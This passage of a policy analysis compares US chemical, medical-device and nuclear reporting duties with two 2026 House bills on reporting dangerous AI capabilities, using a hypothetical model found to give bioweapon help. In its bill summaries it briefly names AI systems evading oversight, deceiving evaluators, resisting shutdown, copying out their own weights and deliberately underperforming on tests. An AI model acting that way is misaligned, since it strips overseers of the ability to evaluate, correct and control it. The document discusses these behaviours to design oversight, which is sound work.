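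A standard would help an AI developer only if it covered the capability in question, and experts would first have to agree on how to measure help with a biological weapon. The presumption also doesn't prevent an authority from acting if it has evidence that a product is dangerous despite meeting the standard, and a result like the one in May could be such evidence.

The manufacturer's own records may be more useful. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must analyse its risks and record the result in technical documentation, then keep that documentation up to date. The European Commission's guidelines include a template with an entry for each potential risk and the measures against it. In the example, the developer might have written in January that the model could not give expert-level help with a weapon. The result in May would contradict that entry. The contradiction would give the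 staff a specific reason to reconsider, though it would not prove that the product was dangerous, and an authority could later compare the two dates.

The non-binding guidelines also tell manufacturers to bear the precautionary principle in mind when they report "any indication that your product is dangerous". This advice may be harder to follow than the CPSC's similar advice to report when in doubt. Unlike an American company, which can deny the defect it reports, a European company that files under Article 9(8) must also correct the product and warn consumers, so it has more to lose by reporting a mere suspicion. The recitals state that an accident report is not an admission of liability, but that passage does not mention reports of dangerous products.

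The manual for the older system encouraged companies that suspected a problem to contact the national authorities and discuss whether they needed to file a report. For uncertain capability findings, a law could replace that informal discussion with a confidential first report and postpone the decision about corrective measures until the authority had examined the evidence.

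## US reporting duties for chemicals, medical devices and nuclear parts

Under both consumer laws, the developer in the example has a respectable argument for staying silent. In the United States it can argue that its model has no defect, and in the European Union that a criminal's use of the model is not foreseeable. Three other US reporting duties cover chemicals, medical devices and parts for nuclear plants. None applies to a language model, but each addresses a problem that the consumer laws leave unresolved.

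| | Chemicals | Medical devices | Nuclear parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act | 21 CFR part 803 | 10 CFR part 21 |
| Trigger | A substance presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned and would be likely to do so if the malfunction recurred | A part contains a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, or breaks a rule relating to such hazards |
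| Knowledge standard | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" | Information that "reasonably suggests" it | Information "reasonably indicating" it |
| Deadline | Immediately, which the agency interprets as 30 calendar days | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to inform a director, then 2 days to notify |
| Recipient | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |

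### A danger that needs no defect

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. According to *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history published by the EPA Alumni Association, section 8(e) of the act addressed a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose the dangers of their chemicals. One example was vinyl chloride, which gave workers a rare liver cancer.

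The U.S. Code requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA once they have information supporting the conclusion that it "presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment". The knowledge standard is the same as in section 15(b), but the duty applies even if the chemical has no defect. A solvent can be pure and work as its maker promised, yet still cause cancer. A company can learn of that risk from a study on rats before any person falls ill.

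Under EPA's guidance (EPA, 2003), a company decides whether a risk is "substantial" by considering how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less the likelihood matters. For cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. Most environmental effects count only if significant exposure is possible.

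EPA also tells companies to ignore a chemical's economic and social benefits, and the cost of restricting it, when they decide whether a risk is substantial. In the CPSC's example, by contrast, a knife is not considered defective because its usefulness outweighs its danger. EPA leaves that comparison until the government decides what to do about the report. Under EPA's approach, the developer in the example could not justify withholding its finding by arguing that doctors and researchers need a model that is good at biology.

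### How much evidence a company needs

Suppose a company finds more tumours in rats given a chemical than in untreated rats. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) states that reasonable support for a conclusion "usually precedes the conclusion", so the company should consider the tumours for immediate reporting and leave the full risk assessment for later. EPA complained that year that some companies were weighing such results against older studies that found nothing, estimating how much of the chemical their workers breathed in, and wrongly discounting serious findings.

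Under the 2003 guidance, the evidence should reliably attribute the effect to the chemical, but it need not prove that the risk is substantial. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can qualify. If a test on cells outside a living body is not enough on its own, a company may consider whether other evidence supports the result before reporting it. A single case of cancer or death in a person is reportable if one or a few chemicals are strongly implicated.

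The 1991 notice adds that a company should not discount serious toxic effects found during research and development, even if it believes nobody is exposed. EPA's guidance treats product research and development as part of manufacturing a chemical for commercial purposes, so the duty can begin before the chemical goes on sale. The consumer laws, by contrast, apply only once a product is on the market.

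These rules would make it hard for the developer to keep its May finding to itself. It has confirmed the result, the possible effect is death on a large scale, and the model has been available since January. If its staff switched off the safeguards for the test, the developer could argue that ordinary customers never receive the dangerous help. A chemical company argues much the same when it says that nobody is exposed to a substance in its laboratory, but EPA does not accept that as a reason to discount the most serious effects. The developer would have to report the finding even if the safeguards worked, and it could describe them in the report.

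The same rule for AI would also have applied to the January tests if they had revealed the capability. It would therefore also cover the developer that knew about a dangerous capability at release and judged its safeguards good enough.

### Information the agency already has

A duty this broad could flood an agency with information it already has. The statute excuses a company from reporting if it has "actual knowledge" that EPA has been adequately informed, so a company cannot assume that someone else has sent in the information.

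Under EPA's guidance, companies need not report information they obtained entirely from an EPA study, a scientific publication or database, or a news report in the United States. Information from a public scientific conference is also exempt under certain conditions. Companies also need not report information separately if they will report it to EPA within set time limits under another law the agency administers.

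The exemption most useful as a model for AI reporting covers results that only corroborate a well-established serious effect of the same chemical. EPA defines corroboration narrowly, comparing the dose, species, route of exposure, severity of the effect and how soon it appears. A new study that finds the same tumours at a far lower dose may therefore still be reportable.

A similar exemption for models could compare the task, the tools and the user's skill. If the developer repeated its May test in June and got the same result, it would have nothing new to report, but it would have to report a June result showing that a complete novice could now do what had previously required a trained biologist. The exemption would also have to depend on what the agency already knows about the particular model. An agency that knows language models do well on biology questions may not know that one of them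 gives expert-level help towards a weapon when connected to a certain tool.

The exemption for published research would transfer less well to AI. It works only if the agency reads the literature, and a paper on a new prompting technique may not mention the models that the technique makes dangerous. The results of a developer's own retest would still be new information under EPA's wording, because the developer would not have obtained them entirely from the paper.

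### Thirty days, and a duty on the staff

The statute requires companies to report "immediately", which EPA originally interpreted as within 15 working days. In 2003, after companies had asked for more time, EPA extended the deadline to 30 calendar days, concluding that important information would still arrive in time. In an emergency such as a dangerous spill, a company should telephone as soon as it knows. According to EPA's question-and-answer page, *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, new information that a company obtains after its first report is also due within 30 days, and EPA's guidance is not binding, although the statutory duty is.

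As under the CPSC's rules, the reporting period starts when any officer or employee who can understand the significance of the information obtains it. Waiting for a committee to discuss the result would not delay the start, but a first result too unreliable to attribute the effect to the model would probably not start the period.

EPA also applies the duty to such employees personally. A company can relieve them of it by setting up an internal procedure that tells staff what to submit, to whom, and what the penalties are for failing to report. The company must also tell an employee promptly, in writing, what it did with the information. If it decided not to report, it must remind the employee that the statute protects their right to go to EPA directly. Senior officials responsible for reporting remain personally liable.

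This procedure would suit an AI company well. It gives the tester a written answer and makes someone senior put their name to a decision not to report. California's SB 53 similarly requires large frontier developers to let employees report dangers internally and anonymously, and to give those employees monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken.

EPA's confidentiality rules suit it much less. The agency may publish health and safety data from a notice even if the company has claimed confidentiality, and it puts any notice that arrives without such a claim in a public file. Publishing this information can protect people who handle a chemical, but publishing the prompts from May would be unsafe.

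Auer and colleagues count over 20,000 substantial-risk submissions between 1977 and 2016, or roughly 500 a year. EPA estimated in 2003 that companies spent an average of 27 hours on an initial report. Some reports had large effects. In the late 1990s, section 8(e) notices drew EPA's attention to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents that had spread through people and wildlife worldwide and caused serious effects in test animals. Its US manufacturer phased it out voluntarily after discussions with EPA, which then strictly limited the use of some 270 related chemicals. This is good evidence that reports can matter before anyone has proved an injury in humans, although people had already been exposed by then.

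### The 1991 audit programme

By 1991 EPA suspected that companies had many reportable studies in their files that they had not submitted. Some companies told the agency that its penalties were high enough to discourage anyone from looking for them. They also accused EPA of changing its interpretation of the law, which it denied.

EPA's Compliance Audit Program offered companies fixed penalties for studies they had failed to report. A company that registered agreed to search its files and submit any study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, it would face no further civil liability for reporting those studies late. EPA warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not register. It first set the program's deadline for October 1991 and later moved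 it to 28 February 1992 (EPA, 1991).

Hewlett-Packard later made a similar bargain after EPA charged it in 1998 with violating several parts of the Act. The settlement capped its liability for an audit of its other sites at $600,000, and the company submitted nine substantial-risk reports. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* claims that each would otherwise have been a million-dollar case. A law requiring developers to report AI capabilities would raise the same problem for findings made before it took effect, and letting developers report those findings at little cost might bring in more of them than the threat of a fine.

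The programme went less smoothly for environmental contamination. Companies asked what counted as "widespread and previously unsuspected" contamination, and in June 1991 EPA suspended that part of its guidance to clarify it. EPA proposed new wording in 1993 and again in 1995, then abandoned the second phase of the audit, which would have covered contamination, and ended the programme in 1996. It did not issue the final guidance until 2003. Companies were therefore under a binding duty for about 12 years without settled guidance on one of its main parts, and the confusion later hurt EPA in its largest case.

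### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical involved in making Teflon, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia in 1951. In 1981 it obtained evidence from pregnant workers and their children that the chemical crosses the human placenta. EPA had only animal data on this until March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over polluted drinking water, sent it documents from the lawsuit that revealed the human data.

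EPA eventually made eight allegations, seven of them under section 8(e). *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memorandum from EPA's head of enforcement, describes them. Besides the placenta data, they covered drinking water with PFOA levels above DuPont's own guideline, and blood samples from two groups of people who lived near the plant. The last three concerned 1997 laboratory studies in which rats inhaled related chemicals.

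The main section 15(b) cases all involved products that had failed in customers' homes, but those three allegations show that EPA was willing to treat an unreported laboratory result as a violation in its own right. However, EPA found the rat studies only because DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents during settlement talks, and it found the 1981 placenta data only because of a private lawsuit.

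The penalty could have been enormous. The law allowed a fine for each day of silence, and almost 20 years had passed. EPA calculated what it might win for the placenta data alone under different rulings:

| What the judge might decide | Maximum for the placenta data |
| --- | --- |
| DuPont owes the full daily fine from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183,837,500 |
| DuPont owes the full daily fine, but only for the five years before EPA's complaint | $16,582,500 |
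| DuPont owes for the whole period, but its silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, so the fine accrues monthly | $6,127,917 |

DuPont was ready to argue that the human data merely confirmed the animal studies it had already submitted, and did not prove a substantial risk. EPA expected to win this argument, but no judge had ever imposed the full daily fine under section 8(e). An AI developer could similarly argue that a new result only confirmed a weaker one it had already reported.

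The drinking-water allegation was weaker because of the audit programme. DuPont had taken part and claimed that EPA had waived enforcement for all reports about contamination. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's documents. EPA agreed to seek penalties on this allegation only for 1992 to 1996.

DuPont settled in December 2005 for $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million for environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The fine was about an eighteenth of the maximum for just one of the eight allegations. A daily penalty therefore deters less than it appears to if an agency doubts that a judge will impose it.

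### Where the chemical comparison fails

A toxic chemical harms people once enough of it enters their bodies, whatever anyone intended. EPA can therefore reasonably treat the sale of a carcinogen as sufficient evidence of exposure, because some of the people who handle it will breathe it in.

A capability usually causes harm only if someone decides to use it, and millions may talk to the model without anyone asking about pathogens. A rat study helps to estimate what a substance will do to the people exposed to it. The May test measures how much the model would help someone who had already decided to build a weapon, but not how many such people there are. The developer could therefore accept EPA's whole method and still argue that its model does not "present" a substantial risk, because no laboratory can measure whether someone will decide to use the model this way.

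The difference matters less for the worst harms. EPA gives exposure little weight when the effect is serious enough, and a legislature could likewise make public access to a model enough to trigger a report when the possible harm is a mass-casualty weapon. But that would be a policy decision about criminals, and EPA's experience with carcinogens does little to justify it. For milder misuse, such as help with writing fraudulent emails, the duty to report would have to depend on how likely the misuse was, which companies would have to guess.

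A chemical's hazards are also more stable than a model's capabilities. A substance that causes tumours in May also caused them in January, even if nobody had looked. What people can do with a model can change when somebody builds a new tool, even if the model's weights stay the same. A developer can also block a dangerous use with a filter, while a chemical company cannot make benzene less carcinogenic. A report about a model would have to state the tools and safeguards to be useful, and it would go out of date sooner.

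The comparison works better for dangers that do not depend on a malicious user. If a test showed that a model would sometimes break into other people's computers unprompted while doing an ordinary task, the harm would come from the model's own behaviour, and its deployment would be a fair measure of exposure to that harm.

### Medical devices and the problem of volume

Under 21 CFR part 803, a medical device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence in the same device, or a similar one the company sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

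Suppose a hospital infusion pump delivers a painkiller at ten times the programmed rate, but a nurse notices at once and the patient is fine. The manufacturer must still consider what could happen if the fault recurred and nobody noticed. It has 30 calendar days to report, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

This rule requires a manufacturer to consider what would happen if a near miss recurred, and a similar requirement would be a sensible addition to any AI incident law. It would help less with the finding in May. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include the claims on its label, or to perform as intended. A model that answers a biology question well has not failed. If the developer had publicly claimed that its model refuses to help with weapons, and the staff got such help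 with the safeguards on, the result would look much more like a malfunction. The developer would then have to consider what would happen if a customer got the same answer. It could argue that death is not "likely" because most customers would do nothing with the answer. "Likely" is harder for a regulator to prove than the "could" in section 15(b).

The device rule also provides the best evidence of what happens when a duty to report hazards before harm produces a great many reports. The FDA says it receives over two million a year. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. Almost two-thirds of them (2,866,693) concerned malfunctions, which the rule covers even when no one is injured, and 13,587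 concerned deaths.

The reports vary in quality. In the same study, 71% arrived within the 30 days, while 9.1% arrived more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. The FDA cautions that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified. It also says they cannot show how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody knows exactly how often people use each device.

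More reports help only if the regulator reads them. *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2009), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, found that reports had roughly doubled between 2003 and 2007 and that the FDA did not consistently read new ones promptly. Since 2018 the FDA has let manufacturers of many devices combine reports of certain malfunctions into quarterly summaries, which saves its staff from reading thousands of near-identical reports.

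These numbers are a poor guide to how many reports AI developers would file. The reports that Everhart and colleagues studied covered more than 88,000 devices from about 3,000 manufacturers, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The number of reports also depends on what the law requires companies to report. A device maker generally reports each event, so a common fault in a popular pump produces a report every time it occurs. A chemical company reports new information and need not report again when another study finds the same thing. That probably explains part of the difference between two million device reports a year and 500 chemical reports, although the chemical figure may also be low because companies kept studies to themselves, as EPA suspected in 1991. A duty to report AI capability findings would produce far fewer reports if it followed the chemical rule.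 If it required a report each time a user obtained a dangerous answer, an agency could soon have the same problem as the FDA.

### Nuclear parts and fixed periods for evaluation

The rule for nuclear parts, 10 CFR part 21, implements a 1974 statute. Its central phrase, a defect that "could create a substantial safety hazard", closely matches the wording of section 15(b), but the NRC defines the terms much more tightly. A substantial safety hazard is a loss of safety function that causes a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. A defect usually begins as a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents.

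Suppose a nuclear plant's contract requires valves to close within five seconds, and a factory test shows that valves from a batch already delivered take eight. The supplier has 60 days from discovering this deviation to determine whether the slow valves could create a substantial safety hazard. If it cannot finish in that time, it must send the NRC an interim report by the 60th day, describing the deviation and stating when the evaluation will be complete. If it concludes that the valves could create such a hazard, it must inform a director or responsible officer within 5 working days. That person then has 2 days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report.

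If a supplier does not know enough about the plant to judge whether a deviation is dangerous, it must tell its customers about the deviation within 5 working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it themselves. Similarly, a developer that sells access to its model may not know what tools a customer has connected to it. Under a comparable rule, the developer would still have to tell its customers about a problem whose danger it could not judge.

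For the finding in May, the timetable would allow about 69 days before the first notice: 60 for the evaluation, 7 for the internal report and 2 more to notify the agency. That is a long time for a capability the developer has already confirmed, but it would suit a surprising result that needs a study with human volunteers. The interim report is the better idea, because the agency learns that a company is investigating something even if the company has not reached a conclusion.

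A company that is slow to write up a test gains time under the NRC's rule, because the 60 days run from "discovery", which the NRC defines as the completion of the documents that first identify the deviation. The CPSC and EPA periods run from when a suitable employee has the information, a starting point that is harder to manipulate.

It is less clear that the finding would count as a deviation. The developer's contracts probably do not limit how much information about pathogens its model may contain, and a result obtained with the safeguards switched off does not breach any promise about them. However, the NRC's definition of a defect also includes a condition that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in a plant's operating licence. An operator may therefore have to report a problem even when every part meets its specification.

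An AI law could use that idea by setting a capability limit, or by adopting the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks, as the California amendment of July 2025 would have done. The developer in May would then compare its result with a written limit instead of arguing about what a defect is. The NRC can rely on such limits because it approves them in the licence before the plant operates, but no agency approves the thresholds that AI developers write.

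## Two bills in Congress: the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act

In the summer of 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that deal directly with AI models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, among other things. The FRONTIER Act contains no such requirement, but it would let the government suspend a dangerous model. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

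### What the AI Incident Reporting Act covers

The shorter bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in June.

The bill would give the Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate the models and developers that meet them. The bill itself sets no computing threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model would also have to report if its changes bring the model over one of the Secretary's thresholds.

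If the Secretary used only capability thresholds, the model in the example might not have met any of them, because the January tests found nothing alarming. In May the developer would learn that its model belonged on the list, but it would have no duty to tell anyone, because the duty applies only to designated models. The Secretary could avoid this by adding a threshold based on computing power, which the words "or other" allow. The rest of this section assumes that the bill covers the model.

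A developer would have to report any of seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- Evading oversight: the model behaves as if it is trying to escape human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, steals them or makes a credible attempt to, or the model appears to be trying to copy them out by itself.
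- Cyberattacks: the model has capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate attacks on important software or infrastructure, on a scale that could pose serious risks.
- AI research: there is evidence that the model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, and the developer has reason to think the consequences could be serious.
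- Weapons: the model has capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate the development, acquisition or use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, by helping people who would otherwise lack the ability.
- Near misses: one of these incidents or harms was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, and only luck or an outsider's conduct prevented it.
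- Additions: the Secretary may add other capabilities, incidents or circumstances by regulation.

None of these categories has a harm requirement.

### Whether a test result is enough

The finding in May closely fits the weapons category. The developer has confirmed that its model gives expert-level help beyond what public sources offer, which could enable someone without that expertise to build a weapon. Because the category uses the word "could", the developer could not decline to report merely because few people want to build one.

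However, the seven days begin when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity "has occurred". A capability is a property of a model, not an event like a theft, so the developer could argue that nothing has occurred until somebody uses the capability. Two other passages support this argument. The near-miss category refers to an "incident or harm" of the types listed before it, including weapons. The Secretary must also consider whether a model has "the capability to engage in" reportable activity, which would be odd wording if having the capability already counted as that activity.

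The better reading is still that the finding is reportable by itself. The drafters excluded some test results from other categories but wrote no such exclusion into the weapons and cyberattack categories. Evasive behaviour doesn't count if it appeared only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A model's attempt to move its own weights counts only if it happens outside a testing environment. Each report must also describe the "relevant incident, behavior, or capability" and state when the developer discovered it. If only the use of a capability counted, the word "capability" would add little.

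The Secretary could settle the question in the guidelines the bill requires, though Congress could settle it more securely by changing "has occurred" to "exists or has occurred".

The AI research category is much narrower because of the words "when unprompted". If staff ask a model to design a better training method and it succeeds, they have prompted it, so the result may not be reportable. The weapons category has no such limit, so it covers even an ability that testers had to work hard to draw out.

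The near-miss category partly addresses the developer's argument that a dangerous answer is harmless unless the user wants to hurt people. It lists "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user" as an example of luck. If a curious student obtained full instructions for a pathogen, the developer could not dismiss the event merely because the student meant no harm. But the harm must also have been "reasonably likely", which would be hard to establish if nobody else saw the instructions.

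The bill's breadth could also cause problems. Many models that are good at programming could help an attacker find security holes, so their developers might owe a report almost as soon as the Secretary designated them. The bill doesn't specify when a new result about a known capability requires another report. Without further guidance, a developer that repeated its May test in June and got the same result could not be sure whether to report again. The statutes on consumer products and chemicals both excuse a company from reporting what the agency already knows. Moran's bill has no such exception, although it instructs the Secretary to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden".

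### What happens to a report under Moran's bill

If the developer confirmed the capability on 10 May, it would have to report by 17 May. The Secretary could shorten that period and would have to require faster reports of any "imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm". A released model that gives weapons help to any customer who asks might well present an ongoing risk. The first report could be incomplete, because the bill lets developers add information as it becomes available.

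The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress about a report of an imminent or ongoing risk. The ten are the party leaders named in the bill from each chamber and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. For other reports the limit is 30 days, but the bill refers to the paragraph on supplemental reports, which is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill means that Congress might never hear of an ordinary report that needed no supplement.

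The confidentiality rules suit reports of capability findings better than the CPSC's or EPA's rules do. Reports would be exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act and state disclosure laws, and the Secretary would have to set up procedures to protect sensitive contents. The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement agencies, under the same restrictions.

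The bill also limits the use of a report against the developer that filed it. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still rely on facts they had obtained independently. Without this protection, a developer may fear that an honest report will be used against it in a lawsuit.

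It is less clear what the Secretary could do about the danger. The bill leaves the government free to use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk. But it gives the Secretary no express power to order the developer to withdraw the model, and such an order would look like regulation. The bill also doesn't provide for warnings to other developers whose models might have the same capability. The government could alert public health agencies and ask the developer for help, but the developer could refuse to change its model.

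The maximum penalty is $2 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could cost up to $60 million, though EPA's experience with DuPont suggests that an agency may settle for far less than the maximum. The Secretary could also inspect records and compel staff to testify, which would help uncover test results that the developer had withheld.

### What counts as an incident in the FRONTIER Act

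Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as California's law, but it removes the harm requirement from two of them. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of the model, even if nobody was injured. The other two categories, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, have nearly the same wording as in California's law.

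The two broadened categories could cover minor events. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the term might include a model that briefly ignored an instruction to stop. Unauthorised access to weights could include an employee who opened the wrong file. A developer might therefore have to report a small security lapse within days, but not the far more serious finding in May, which fits none of the four categories.

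The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk more broadly than California does. California requires "expert-level" assistance with a weapon, while the bill covers any assistance that "is not publicly available" if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of the listed scale of harm. The bill also adds cyber weapons, so a model that helps a human attacker could pose a catastrophic risk under the bill when it may not under California's definition. The broader definition does not make a test result reportable as an incident, because the incident category still requires harm from the risk.

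A developer would have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

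The FRONTIER Act's knowledge standard is better than the one in Moran's bill. Under Moran's wording, the developer must know or "reasonably believe" that something reportable has occurred. A company could claim that it never formed a belief, because its testers filed the May result and nobody drew a conclusion from it. This excuse would fail under the FRONTIER Act, whose standard is whether the facts were enough for a reasonable belief.

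### A separate channel for catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would also create a confidential channel through which large frontier developers could report on catastrophic risk to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines large frontier developers as those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.

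The sponsors describe this channel as broader than the bill makes it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers must report catastrophic risk arising from their models, "including internal use". The bill requires the Under Secretary to set up a channel for such reports, but developers must submit only summaries of risks from their internal use of models, at least every three months or on another reasonable schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. They would not have to use the channel to report risks from customers' use of a model, although the bill's rules on transparency reports and outside verifiers cover those risks.

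The May finding mostly concerns what customers could do. The developer might mention it in a quarterly summary if it thought an employee could misuse the model, but otherwise it could leave the finding out. Changing "internal use" to "development, deployment or internal use" would make the text match the sponsors' description, although a quarterly summary would still be slow.

The developer could at least volunteer the finding through a channel designed for risks, whereas California's channel is for incidents that have already happened. The Under Secretary would have to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, but state attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. The bill's express exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers material that developers and verifiers submit under a different section. General exemptions for confidential business information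 might protect a report on catastrophic risk, but Moran's bill gives a clearer assurance of confidentiality.

The bill's transparency rules could also reveal the capability if the developer itself added the tool to its product after the May test. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, with sensitive details removed. A new feature can count as a substantial modification, so the developer might have to publish the new assessment and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If customers connected the tool themselves, the rule would probably not apply.

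The bill's closest thing to a capability trigger applies to outside verifiers. A very large frontier developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and reports at least every six months. It must report again within seven days if it determines, "in light of new information, emergent model capabilities, or material changes", that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

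In January, the verifier might have approved safeguards for a model whose weapons knowledge seemed limited. If the verifier learned of the May result and concluded that those safeguards were now inadequate, it would have to notify the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have seven days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond.

But the verifier has to learn of the result first. The developer must give the verifier access to records on request, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to volunteer a surprising test result. The seven days also start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could be weeks after the test. Smaller frontier developers do not need such a verifier.

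The standard for an acceptable level of risk is also a problem because it requires the verifier to decide whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This resembles the CPSC's reasoning about knives. A verifier could reasonably find that a model's value to medicine justified the risk and therefore send no additional report. EPA's rule for chemicals avoids this problem by leaving benefits out of the decision to report.

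### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

Suppose the Secretary learned of the May finding and served a provisional order on 1 June. The developer would have until 11 June to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the developer requested one on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 11 July. The provisional order would lapse by 16 July. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could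 be renewed only on new findings.

Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

The bill leaves unclear how soon the disaster would have to be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that is present today even if any attack is years away. The Secretary could then argue that the finding in May justified an order.

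Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and promotes independent verification, seems to read section 8 more narrowly. It asked for tools to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A court might agree, since the literal reading gives the word "imminent" almost no effect. On either reading, the Secretary's power would do little if the developer had no duty to reveal the danger and nobody else discovered it.

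Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used that ground to justify a measure such as June's export control directive on Mythos and Fable, the developer could challenge it in court. This might make companies somewhat less afraid that disclosing a finding would lead to sudden, improvised restrictions.

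### The example under both bills

This table compares how the two bills would treat the finding in May and some variations on it, assuming that both bills cover the developer and its model.

| What the developer learns | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In May, a released model gives expert-level help towards a biological weapon, with no known misuse | Probably reportable within seven days | Not an incident; the developer may volunteer it, and a verifier that learns of it may have to report |
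| The January tests reveal the same capability before release | Probably reportable within seven days | Not an incident; the developer must publish its risk assessment, with redactions, when it releases the model |
| A customer has made a pathogen and plans to release it, but nobody is ill | Reportable, probably in under seven days | Not an incident on a literal reading |
| Police arrest that customer just before the attack | Reportable, including as a near miss | Not an incident on a literal reading |
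| A thief copies the model's weights, but no harm follows | Reportable within seven days | Reportable within 72 hours |
| The January tests found nothing because the model deliberately underperformed | Probably reportable as deception of evaluators | Reportable only if the deception subverted the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk |

Under Moran's bill, the government would learn about the danger in May but have little power to act. The FRONTIER Act would give it that power, but it might not get the information. Congress could combine the two bills without much difficulty by adding Moran's weapons and cyberattack categories to the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents. The Under Secretary would then receive capability findings, and the Secretary of Commerce could use section 8 in the worst cases. But developers would lose the protection Moran's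 bill offers against regulators' use of their reports, so they might test less or describe their results more cautiously.

### Arguments over scope and state laws

In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act's scope, saying that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". This focus limits the burden on small firms, but it could miss a dangerous capability in a cheaper model. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Moran's bill is more flexible, because the Secretary could choose thresholds that measure capability directly.

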